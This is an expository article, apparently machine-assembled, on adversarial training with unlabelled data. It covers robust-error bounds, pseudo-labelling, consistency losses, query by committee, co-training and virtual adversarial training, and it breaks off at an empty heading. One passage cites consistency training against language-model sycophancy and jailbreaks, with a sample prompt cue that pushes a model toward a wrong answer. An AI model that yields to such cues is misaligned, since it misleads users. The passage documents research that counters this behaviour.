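# Adversarial training with unlabelled data: self-training, consistency losses and labelling by disagreement

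## What adversarial training needs labels for

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within set limits, to make the current model fail. The aim is a model that still gives the right answer when somebody tampers with the input. The method needs far more data than ordinary training, and labelled data is expensive because a person has to attach the correct answer, the label, to every item. Unlabelled inputs are much cheaper. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of images, which anyone can scrape off the web but people must be hired to label. How far unlabelled inputs can replace labelled ones depends on what adversarial training uses labels for, and it relies on them less than one might expect.

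### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function *f* that assigns an input *x*, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural-network classifier has adjustable parameters θ. It computes a probability for every class and picks the most probable one. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*), which is large when the network gives the correct label *y* a low probability. The standard error is the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

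An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, a change people can't see. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the network's answer as "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it. The photograph and its altered copy are an equivalent pair, meaning two inputs that should receive the same answer.

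Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Take a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by ε·*m*·*n*, where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. Photographs have many pixels, so this increase can be large even when ε is small. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

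The perturbation set *B*(*x*) contains all the altered versions of *x* that are assumed to keep its correct label. For images, it is commonly the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Text has no such measure of distance, so researchers usually build the alterations by hand or by rule. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs a clean prompt to a language model with a wrapped copy that adds an irrelevant cue. For example, the clean prompt asks what 2+2 is and offers (A) 5 or (B) 4, and the wrapped prompt adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the same question. The right answer is B both times, but a model that isn't robust may switch to A.

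The word "assumed" in that definition matters. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in use, which differ in what they compare the model's answer *f*(*x*′) on the altered input with:

- the true label of the altered input *x*′;
- the true label of the original *x*;
- the model's own answer *f*(*x*) on the original.

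Only comparison with the true label of *x*′ establishes a mistake, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that labels for altered inputs are usually missing. Adversarial training therefore uses the original's label instead. Comparison with *f*(*x*) needs no label. Diochnos and colleagues show that all three definitions coincide if the model is right on the original and the alteration doesn't change the true label. Neither condition holds in general, and some small alterations change what an image shows.

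### The worst alteration

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on inputs as they come. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within each perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

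The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the alteration that most increases the loss of a fixed network. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the network to reduce its loss on those alterations while they are held fixed. If the true inner maximum is small enough for some input, no permitted alteration of that input can make the network misclassify it.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a neural network of useful size. The usual approximation is projected gradient ascent, mostly called PGD. For images, it works as follows.

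1. Pick a random starting point inside the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss. Move every pixel one small fixed step in the harmful direction.
3. Push any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit (the projection).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then train the network on the resulting image with the original's label.

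For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and took seven steps of size 2.

Step 4 relies on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the loss at the worst input also gives a direction for improving the whole min-max objective, provided that certain smoothness conditions hold. Neural networks violate those conditions, and the search finds only an approximate worst input, so the justification is partly empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks will not find inputs with much higher loss. They concede that isolated, far worse points could still exist.

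Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set. When it is measured with an attack, the true figure may be lower, because the attack's search can miss alterations that the model misclassifies. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it is a mathematically proven lower bound on robust accuracy that holds whatever the attack.

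Adversarial training uses the label *y* both to search for a perturbation that drives the network away from the correct answer and to train the network to restore that answer. One human label covers a whole perturbation set, since nobody relabels the altered copies. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to active learning, in which the learning procedure chooses the inputs that people should label. In adversarial training, a rule that copies labels from nearby points replaces the human. The original input still needs a label, and the next step is to see how much of the robust error depends on that label.

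### Splitting robust error in two

Robust error is the probability that at least one member of the perturbation set gets a wrong answer. The unaltered input belongs to its own perturbation set, so an input can fail in exactly two ways. Either the model is wrong on *x* to begin with, or it is right on *x* and some alteration changes its answer. The two cases cannot overlap, and their probabilities add up:

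$$R_{\text{rob}} = \underbrace{P\big(f(x)\neq y\big)}_{\text{standard error}} + P\big(f(x)=y \ \text{and}\ f(x')\neq f(x)\ \text{for some } x'\in B(x)\big)$$

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the second term the boundary error because it counts inputs that are on the correct side of the classifier's decision boundary but close enough for an adversarial perturbation to push them across. The equation is exact, but both terms still contain *y*, because computing them requires knowing whether the model classified *x* correctly.

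Now drop the requirement that the model be right on *x*. The second event then covers more cases, so its probability can only rise or stay the same:

$$R_{\text{rob}} \le \underbrace{P\big(f(x)\neq y\big)}_{\text{standard error}} + \underbrace{P\big(f(x')\neq f(x)\ \text{for some } x'\in B(x)\big)}_{\text{instability}}$$

The second term, instability, depends only on the model and the inputs, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate it. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, prove a version for a finite training set, in which the instability term also needs no labels. They replace the standard error with the error on the labelled examples plus the usual statistical allowance for a limited sample.

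In an invented example, a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly. An attack changes its answer on 30 of those 90 images and on 4 of the 10 it had wrong.

| | Answer holds | Answer changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong on the original | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Robust error is 10 + 30 = 40%. Instability is 34%, so the bound is 10 + 34 = 44%. The bound is 4 points too high because it counts the four images that are both wrong and unstable twice. This gap can never be larger than the standard error, so the bound is close for an accurate classifier.

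Instability also gives a lower bound on robust error. If a model gives two different answers within one perturbation set, at least one of them is wrong, so every unstable input is also a robust error. In the example, someone with no labels would see only the bottom row of the table but could still conclude that robust error is at least 34%. To get the exact figure, they would also need to know which originals the model gets wrong, which is ten labels' worth of knowledge.

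Low instability is worth nothing on its own, though. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this becomes awkward: they cut the line from 0 to 1 into segments of length ε whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. Answering "positive" everywhere gives an instability of zero and an error of one half. The classifier that knows every label has a standard error of zero and, by their definition, a robust error of 100%, because every point lies within ε of a segment with the other label. (The case breaks the assumption that alterations keep the label. Judged by the true labels of the altered points, the second classifier never errs.)

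To estimate instability, the attack maximises the difference between the network's probabilities on *x* and on *x*′ instead of the loss against *y*. This difference is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence is at its minimum when *x*′ = *x*, so its gradient there is zero and a search that began there would never move. Zhang and colleagues, who built the training loss TRADES on this split, therefore add a tiny amount of random noise to *x* before the first step. Like any attack, the search can miss alterations that exist, so the estimate of instability tends to be too low, and adding it to the standard error does not give a guarantee.

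### Three ways to use an unlabelled input

The simplest way to use unlabelled data is to have a model supply the missing labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, adapt self-training, an old method of learning from partly labelled data. They train a first model in the ordinary way on the labelled data, use it to assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to the unlabelled pool, and then train a second model adversarially on both. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, write the second model's objective as a weighted sum of the average worst-case loss on the labelled inputs and the average worst-case loss on the pseudo-labelled pool.

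This assumes that the first model is mostly right on unaltered inputs from the pool. Carmon and colleagues think the assumption reasonable because the labelled data alone already yield accurate classifiers, just not robust ones. The price of a wrong pseudo-label is easy to work out. Write *ŷ* for the pseudo-label. The final model can fail on an input only if *ŷ* is wrong or if the model departs from *ŷ* somewhere in the perturbation set, so

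$$R_{\text{rob}} \le P(\hat{y}\neq y) + P\big(f(x')\neq \hat{y}\ \text{for some } x'\in B(x)\big)$$

Adversarial training on the pool can reduce the second term but not the first. If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and the training succeeds completely, the model will misclassify those inputs and every altered copy of them.

The second use is based on setting *ŷ* equal to the model's own current answer *f*(*x*), which turns this inequality back into the earlier one. A consistency loss penalises differences between the model's predictions on the two members of an equivalent pair, so it needs no stored label. Uesato and colleagues compute the target from a frozen copy of the current parameters, so that each update pulls the prediction on *x*′ towards the prediction on *x*, and the target changes as the model improves.

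This helps only if the two inputs really are equivalent and something else keeps the shared answer correct. With images, an ordinary loss on labelled data does that. Irpan and colleagues rely on what the language model can already do. They train it to respond to the wrapped prompt as it responds to the clean one, and they say this teaches the model no new good behaviour. Their method also has a clear target, the response to the clean prompt. Two paraphrases of a question provide no such target. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found that rewording a question turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so a penalty on the difference could spread either right or wrong answers.

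The remaining use of disagreement is to choose inputs for which paying for a label seems likely to be informative. When the model disagrees with itself on an equivalent pair, this proves that it is wrong on at least one of the two inputs, but doesn't show which. An annotator, meaning a person or some other source more reliable and more expensive than the model, can provide the correct label, which applies to both inputs. This assumes that the annotator is right, that the pair is equivalent, and that the mistakes worth paying to correct show up as disagreements.

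The last assumption is the least likely to hold. In the example with 100 images, a search for disagreement would send 34 to the annotator. The model misclassifies four of these in their original form and classifies the other 30 correctly until they are attacked. The annotator would never see the six images on which the model is wrong and stays wrong under attack. Pseudo-labels from the same model would repeat its errors on those six, and a consistency loss would do little or nothing to correct them.

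## 1992–2012: asking for a label where predictors disagree

The idea of requesting labels only where predictors disagree is about twenty years older than adversarial examples. It was first studied on learning problems simple enough to analyse completely, which makes it easy to see what we can infer about error from disagreement and which assumptions the inference depends on.

### Query by committee

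*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) starts with a game of guessing a threshold between 0 and 1. Inputs above the threshold are positive and inputs below it are negative. Each possible threshold is a hypothesis, or candidate classifier. The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit all the labels so far, which here is the interval between the largest input labelled negative and the smallest labelled positive.

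If the inputs arrive at random, most of them soon fall outside this interval, and their labels add no information. Asking for the label of the midpoint halves the interval every time. If the learner then picks a threshold at random from the remaining interval, its expected error is a third of the interval's length, or about 0.03% after ten midpoint questions. With random inputs, it would need about 2,000 labels to reach the same expected error.

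The same reasoning applies to any version space. Suppose that a fraction *F* of the hypotheses classify some input as positive and the rest classify it as negative, and that each hypothesis is equally likely to be the true one. A positive label then arrives with probability *F* and removes a share 1 − *F* of the hypotheses. A negative label arrives with probability 1 − *F* and removes a share *F*. The expected share removed is

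$$F(1-F) + (1-F)F = 2F(1-F)$$

This is largest, at one half, when the hypotheses split evenly, and zero when they all agree.

For most learners nobody can calculate *F*, because the version space has too complicated a shape. But two hypotheses drawn from it at random disagree with probability 2*F*(1 − *F*), which is also the expected share of the version space that the label would remove. So a committee of two is enough to find useful questions. Its members disagree on an evenly split input half the time, and on an input with a 99-to-1 split only 2% of the time.

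Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, turn this into a complete procedure:

1. Take the next unlabelled input from a random stream.
2. Draw two hypotheses at random from the version space and compare their predictions.
3. If the predictions match, discard the input. If they differ, ask for the label and remove every hypothesis that contradicts it.
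4. Stop after a long enough run of discarded inputs.

The stopping rule needs no labels beyond those already requested. For a target error of 1%, a 5% allowed chance of failure and 50 labels requested so far, the learner stops after about 1,200 discards in a row. The rule works because the true classifier is, by assumption, one more random draw from the version space. A randomly chosen hypothesis is therefore as likely to disagree with the true classifier as with another randomly chosen hypothesis, so the learner can measure its error rate without labels. This equality fails when the committee members share a mistake.

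### When the number of labels falls exponentially

Freund and colleagues prove that the procedure needs at most this many labels, except with a small probability δ:

$$n_0 = \frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

Here *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings the hypotheses can produce, and *m*₀ is the number of unlabelled inputs the procedure examines. The quantity *g* is a lower bound on the expected information from each label, in bits, where a label that halves the version space gives one bit.

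Since *m*₀ grows roughly in inverse proportion to the target error, halving the error about doubles the number of unlabelled inputs but adds only a roughly constant number of labels, which is why the saving is called exponential. The proof rests on the fact that the information in the labels of *all* the inputs grows only with the logarithm of their number, because a learner that has seen many of the labels can predict most of the rest. Each label that the committee requests adds at least *g* bits on average, so the requests must become rarer as the number of inputs grows.

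The result holds only if the VC dimension is finite, every label is correct, one of the hypotheses is exactly right, and the learner is given the probability of each hypothesis in advance. The guaranteed minimum *g* must also be above zero, which Freund and colleagues had to prove separately for each family of classifiers. For one idealised family of linear classifiers, they proved a minimum of 0.672 bits per label, however many dimensions the inputs have. They then extended the proof to the perceptron, which classifies inputs by the sign of a weighted sum.

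Gaining information isn't enough to ensure low error, either. Suppose there are two kinds of input, each with its own hidden threshold. A learner that constructs its own questions could ask only about one threshold, gain a full bit every time, and never improve on half of its inputs. The committee avoids this because it picks from inputs as they naturally occur. Natural inputs are also ones that people can label. Freund and colleagues recount that when Baum and Lang had a program construct questions about handwriting, many of the images it produced contained no recognisable character. However, the committee has to wait for a natural input that its members disagree on, and Seung and colleagues point out that this wait grows in inverse proportion to the error.

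Sampling hypotheses at random from the version space is impractical for most learners, so later researchers formed committees in other ways. For example, *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection* (Rivera, Stratil and Lienkamp, 2025) compares one model's predictions on a laser scan with its predictions on the scan's mirror image.

### Two views of one input

In 1998, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell published another way to get two predictors. They divided the features of each input into two views, either of which should be enough to identify the class. For a web page, one view is the words on the page and the other is the words in the links that lead to it. The two views form an equivalent pair because they describe the same page and so share its label.

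Their method, co-training, trains one classifier per view on a few labelled pages. Each classifier then pseudo-labels the unlabelled pages on which it is most confident and adds them to the other classifier's training set. The process repeats with the enlarged sets. This exchange can correct mistakes that self-training would repeat, because a page with misleading text may have clear links.

Co-training uses no human labels beyond the initial set. In *Selective Sampling With Redundant Views*, Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2000) describe co-testing, which keeps the two views but adds labels from a person. It trains a classifier on each view, finds the unlabelled inputs on which the two predictions differ, gets a person to label one of them, and retrains both classifiers.

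Classifiers trained on different views can expose a mistake that all members of an ordinary committee would share. Muslea and colleagues imagine a learner that keeps every condition common to the positive examples it has seen. If an irrelevant attribute is true of 99% of inputs, the learner will probably treat it as a requirement, and so will every member of a committee trained on the same examples. They all reject the rare inputs without the attribute, so they never disagree about them, and learning stops at the wrong rule. With two views, the classifier whose view excludes the attribute accepts some of those inputs, and because the two classifiers disagree, one of those inputs is sent to the annotator.

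Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2006), in *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, tested co-testing on the task of classifying 1,042 web pages as university course homepages or other pages. They trained two naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from individual words, one on the page text and the other on the link text. They started with 6 labelled pages chosen at random. In each of 175 rounds, they requested the label of one page on which the classifiers disagreed with nearly equal confidence. They held out each tenth of the pages in turn for testing.

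Co-training reached close to 95% accuracy with 12 labelled and 933 unlabelled pages, but was still at 95% with 180 labelled pages. Co-testing was below 95% with fewer than 40 labels, but eventually reached 98%, less than half co-training's error rate.

Some of this advantage may come from the choice of classifier. Muslea and colleagues acknowledge that Brefeld and Scheffer (2004) reached 99% with 12 labelled pages, without asking an annotator for more labels, by combining a method related to co-training with support vector machines, a stronger type of classifier. The naive Bayes comparison still suggests that pseudo-labels can leave errors that a person's labels remove, though how many depends on the classifier.

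Conflicts are useful only if the task can be learned from either view. Muslea and colleagues also used co-testing to learn rules for extracting items such as prices from web pages, and their best version failed to find a perfect rule for 3 of 33 tasks. In those three, one view was much less accurate than the other. Most conflicts came from mistakes in the weaker view that more labels could not fix. The stronger view was already right on those examples, so the annotator's answers improved neither view's rule much.

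### What disagreement proves

Co-testing relies on the fact that every disagreement on an equivalent pair contains at least one error. The same fact gives a lower bound on average error, with no need for a probability model. Write *D* for the disagreement rate, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the error rates on the two members. Then

$$D \le e_1 + e_2 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{e_1+e_2}{2} \ge \frac{D}{2}$$

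If the predictions differ on 12% of pairs, the average error is at least 6%. (The bound on robust error in the previous section had no factor of one half, because robust error counts a pair as a failure if either member fails, whereas average error counts the members separately.)

With only two classes, it is possible to say exactly what the bound leaves out:

$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2} = \frac{D}{2} + P(\text{both wrong})$$

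When there is only one wrong answer to give, two wrong predictions always agree, so the last term contributes nothing to *D*. If the disagreement rate is 12%, that term could be anything from zero to the 88% of pairs on which the predictions match, and the average error could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

### When agreement means something

To get an upper bound on error, one has to limit how often the two predictions are wrong together. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, do this with an assumption that they take from Blum and Mitchell, that the two views *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent given the label *y*:

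$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid y) = P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid y)$$

For web pages, this means that among course homepages, the words on the page do not help predict the words in the links. The class is the only connection between the views, so if two classifiers agree far more often than they would by chance, their predictions must carry information about the class.

A simplified case shows how much this assumption helps. Suppose there are two classes and both classifiers have the same error rate *e* within each class. Under independence, they are both wrong with probability *e*² and disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A disagreement rate of 12% then gives *e* = 6.4%, barely above the 6% minimum that holds without it. The other solution, *e* = 93.6%, describes two classifiers that separate the classes equally well but swap their names. A few labels are enough to tell the two solutions apart, but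 no amount of unlabelled data is.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove a bound for any number of classes, for unequal error rates and for classifiers that sometimes abstain. If the first classifier gives a different answer on a share *q* of the inputs that the second assigns to some class, then with unlimited unlabelled data the first classifier's error rate on that class is at most *q*/(1 − 2*q*), again provided that someone works out which class is which. For *q* = 12% the bound is about 16%. With a finite sample, the bound is looser by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. The theorem requires *q* to be below one half for every class, and enough inputs in each class to check this. These requirements rule out two classifiers that agree only because both always give the same answer.

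They concede that the independence assumption is "at best only approximately true in practice". Steven Abney showed in 2002 that a weaker condition is enough, but Muslea and colleagues complain that he defined it only in theory and didn't explain what it would mean for real data. The assumption has been hard to drop. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training* (2025) still proves its convergence result under "standard co-training assumptions".

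Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2002) built a family of text-classification problems in which they could control how strongly the views were correlated. Existing methods that combined labelled and unlabelled data did not perform consistently well across the range of correlations. A method that also asked people for labels did better, and the experiments suggest that the requested labels compensated for the correlation.

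### An image and its altered copy

An image and a slightly altered copy are far from independent views. If they were independent, then among pictures of cats, a network would be just as likely to misclassify the copy whether or not it had misclassified the original. But the two pictures are almost identical, and the same network classifies both. If it mistakes a cat for a dog because of an odd pose, it will probably make the same mistake on the copy, where the pose is the same.

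Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a network is wrong on 10% of the originals and 10% of the copies in each. If the errors were independent, it would be wrong on both members of 1% of pairs and label the two members differently in 18%. If nine out of ten mistakes instead carry over from the original to the copy, it is wrong on both members of 9% of pairs and labels them differently in only 2%. Applying the bound of Dasgupta and colleagues to this 2% would give a maximum error of about 2.1%, although the true error is 10%. The lower bound of 1% still holds but is too low to be of much use.

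A second network doesn't necessarily help if both networks get the same pixels as input. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, trained two networks to agree on unlabelled images, and fed them the labelled images in different orders to keep them different. The networks gradually became the same function and could no longer correct each other. With 30,000 unlabelled images, their pseudo-labels were about as accurate as those from ordinary self-training.

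An attack raises *D* and therefore the lower bound on error, but it still doesn't reveal mistakes that stay the same under every permitted alteration. Rewording a question likewise doesn't reveal a language model's error if the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Low disagreement is even weaker evidence of correctness after training on a consistency loss, which rewards agreement even on wrong answers.

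## 2013–2021: training a model to agree with itself on unlabelled inputs

Researchers developed the main consistency losses for semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. They wanted low error on ordinary test images with as few labels as possible. Robust accuracy was at most a secondary goal, even when they trained with adversarial perturbations.

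Researchers mostly tested these methods on two image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, horses and cars. SVHN has 73,257 training photographs of house numbers, and the task is to name the digit in the middle. To imitate a shortage of labels, researchers kept the labels of a few hundred or a few thousand images and treated the rest as unlabelled.

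In 2013, Dong-Hyun Lee trained deep networks on pseudo-labels taken from their own predictions. Because the network already predicts the label it is trained on, this mostly makes it more confident, whether the label is right or wrong. A consistency loss instead compares two predictions made under different conditions and trains the network to reduce any difference between them.

### Two predictions for one input

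Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, got their two predictions by altering the network. They started from dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. Each random choice produces a slightly different "child" of the full network, and they called the collection of children a pseudo-ensemble. For every unlabelled input, they drew two children, added random noise to the input, and penalised differences between the children's outputs and between their inner layers. Because both children share the full network's parameters, gradients pass through both in the objective as written, and neither serves as a fixed target. The penalty reduces the kind of disagreement that makes a committee useful in active learning.

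On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their error with 600 labels was 2.44%, compared with 4.01% for Lee's method and 7.59% for dropout trained on the labelled digits alone. With 100 labels, their error was 10.79%, slightly worse than Lee's 10.49%, but Lee's network had an extra stage of pre-training. When they also used pre-training, their error fell to 5.21%.

Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, simplified this and altered the images as well. Their Π-model runs each image through the network twice, with different dropout, noise, shifts and mirror-flips, and compares only the final outputs. If *z* and *z̃* are the two lists of class probabilities and *C* is the number of classes, the loss is

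$$\text{loss on labelled images} \;+\; w(t)\cdot\text{average of}\ \frac{1}{C}\lVert z-\tilde z\rVert^2$$

The average includes both labelled and unlabelled images, and *w*(*t*) is a weight that changes during training. Gradients again pass through both predictions. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, adding the consistency loss reduced the error from 34.85% to 12.36%.

### Collapse to a constant answer

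A model that gives the same answer for every input has zero consistency loss, so only the loss on labelled images penalises it. With ten equally common classes, the best constant answer gives each class a probability of 10%, for a cross-entropy loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 per labelled image.

An untrained network gives nearly the same answer for every input, and a heavy consistency penalty can keep it that way, because any step that begins to separate the classes also tends to make its predictions on two altered copies of an image differ. Laine and Aila therefore start the penalty's weight, *w*(*t*), at zero and raise it over the first 80 epochs (passes through the training data). If they raised it too fast, the network easily got stuck and did not classify the images in any meaningful way.

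Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, describe confirmation bias, a milder form of the same problem. The network generates its own targets, and some are wrong. If agreement with those targets is weighted more heavily than the labelled loss, the network stops learning anything new. The paper identifies two remedies, producing better targets and choosing the perturbations more carefully.

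### Averaging the target

The Π-model's target is a single noisy prediction. Laine and Aila's second method, temporal ensembling, replaces it with a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. After each epoch, the average *Z* is updated with the new prediction *z*:

$$Z \leftarrow \alpha Z + (1-\alpha)z$$

Temporal ensembling keeps a running average *Z* of each image's past predictions, with the decay rate α set to 0.6. Since *Z* starts at zero, the method divides it by 1 − α^*t* after *t* epochs to get probabilities that sum to one. The resulting target is a constant, so gradients pass only through the current prediction. Each image needs one evaluation per epoch instead of the Π-model's two, which makes training about twice as fast. On SVHN with 500 labels, the error fell from the Π-model's 6.65% to 5.12%, but on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels it fell only from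 12.36% to 12.16%.

Laine and Aila also tested the method with wrong labels. When they replaced half of SVHN's labels with random ones, it lost almost no accuracy, and with 80% random labels it still classified over 90% of the digits correctly. If the random labels in the 80% case are spread evenly over ten digits, 28% of the images of any digit still carry the right label and each wrong label appears on only 8%, so a network that has to give similar images the same answer does best by giving the right one. A model's own mistakes, by contrast, tend to fall on images that resemble each other, where the wrong label can easily be in the majority.

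Temporal ensembling updates each image's target only once per epoch, so the larger the pool, the longer a target stays out of date. Tarvainen and Valpola avoid the delay by averaging the network's parameters instead of its predictions. Their Mean Teacher method keeps a second network, the teacher, whose parameters θ′ follow those of the network in training, the student:

$$\theta'_t = \alpha\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

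Here α is 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later. The teacher and the student receive differently altered copies of the same image, and gradients pass only through the student. On SVHN with 250 labels, the error was 4.35%, compared with 9.69% for the Π-model. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it was 12.31%, no better than temporal ensembling. A stronger network architecture reduced this to 6.28%.

Mean Teacher's most striking result on the value of unlabelled data came from SVHN's extra images. With 500 labels and no extra images, its error was 4.18%. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images from the extra set cut the error to 2.46%, about the same as the 2.50% it reached with all 73,257 labels and no extra images.

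### Virtual adversarial training

Random noise is an inefficient way to look for disagreement, because a network can be stable in almost every direction and very sensitive in a few. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed searching for the most sensitive direction using the network's current prediction as a "virtual" label in place of the missing one. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) developed the method in full.

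Write *p*(*y*|*x*, θ) for the network's class probabilities and θ̂ for a fixed copy of its current parameters. The loss on an input *x*, labelled or not, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* between the prediction on *x* and the prediction on its worst nearby alteration:

$$D\big[\,p(y|x,\hat\theta),\ p(y|x+r^*,\theta)\,\big],\qquad r^*=\arg\max_{\lVert r\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} D\big[\,p(y|x,\hat\theta),\ p(y|x+r,\hat\theta)\,\big]$$

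The limit ε applies to the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), not to each pixel separately. Miyato and colleagues average this loss over all inputs and add it to the ordinary loss on the labelled ones. In all their experiments, they gave the two terms equal weight and tuned only ε.

The fast attack of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step along the gradient of the loss at the original image. That fails here, as it does in TRADES, because the divergence *D*(*r*), a function of the perturbation *r*, has its minimum of zero at *r* = 0, so its gradient there is zero. With a true label, the problem doesn't normally arise because the loss is rarely at its minimum on the original image.

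Since the value and the gradient both vanish, the first useful term in the expansion of *D* is the second-order one:

$$D(r)\approx \tfrac12\, r^{\top} H r$$

*H* is the matrix of the divergence's second derivatives at *r* = 0, and describes how sharply the divergence curves upwards in each direction. Its eigenvectors *u*₁, *u*₂, … are perpendicular, and multiplying them by *H* scales them by factors λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 without rotating them. Among perturbations of length ε, the one along *u*₁ gives the largest approximate divergence, ½ε²λ₁, so the worst perturbation is approximately ε*u*₁.

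A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so *H* has more than nine million entries, and finding its eigenvectors exactly would be far too slow to repeat for every image. Power iteration gets round this. Take a random direction *d* and write it as a sum *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + …. Multiplying by *H* gives

$$Hd = a_1\lambda_1u_1 + a_2\lambda_2u_2 + \dots$$

Each multiplication strengthens the part along *u*₁ relative to the others, so repeated multiplication turns *d* towards *u*₁. Even this doesn't require *H* itself. At a point a tiny distance ξ along *d*, the gradient is

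$$\nabla D(\xi d)\approx \nabla D(0)+\xi Hd=\xi Hd$$

One ordinary gradient calculation, slightly away from the original image, thus gives the direction of *Hd*. For each image, the algorithm is:

1. Compute the network's class probabilities on *x* and hold them fixed as the target.
2. Draw a random direction *d* of length 1.
3. Compute the gradient *g* of the divergence at *x* + ξ*d*, with ξ equal to one millionth.
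4. Set the perturbation to *r* = ε*g*/‖*g*‖.
5. Adjust the network to lower the divergence between the target and its prediction on *x* + *r*, treating both the target and *r* as constants.

Further iterations, which repeat steps 2 and 3 with *g*/‖*g*‖ as the new direction, didn't help. The CIFAR-10 error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. The first multiplication by *H* is likely to improve *d* the most. Ten probabilities that add up to one have only nine degrees of freedom, so *H* has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, and a single multiplication removes everything in *d* that lies along the thousands of directions to which the prediction is insensitive. Miyato and colleagues warn that one iteration may not be enough for other data or models. With one iteration, training takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

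These are their error rates:

| Method | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations, small network | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| Virtual adversarial training, small network | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| Virtual adversarial training, large network | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| The same, with an entropy penalty | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Large network with image augmentation | 5.42% | 11.36% |
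| The same, with an entropy penalty | 3.86% | 10.55% |

The first two rows differ only in how the perturbation is chosen, so they give the clearest evidence that searching for it helps. The entropy penalty, which also needs no labels, discourages predictions that spread probability over several classes. Some of the method's lead over its rivals came from this penalty. Without it, the augmented network's 5.42% error on SVHN was worse than the Π-model's 4.82%.

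None of this shows strong robust accuracy. Miyato and colleagues tested robustness only against perturbations from their own one-step search, and a network trained with the method made fewer mistakes on these than one trained without it. That search uses the curvature at the original image and can miss worse points further away. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks, describes the perturbation as a way to smooth a model, not to make it misclassify. The ε that gave the best CIFAR-10 accuracy was large enough to produce images "on the verge of total corruption". Versions that aim at robust accuracy came in 2019.

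### Strong alterations and a confidence threshold

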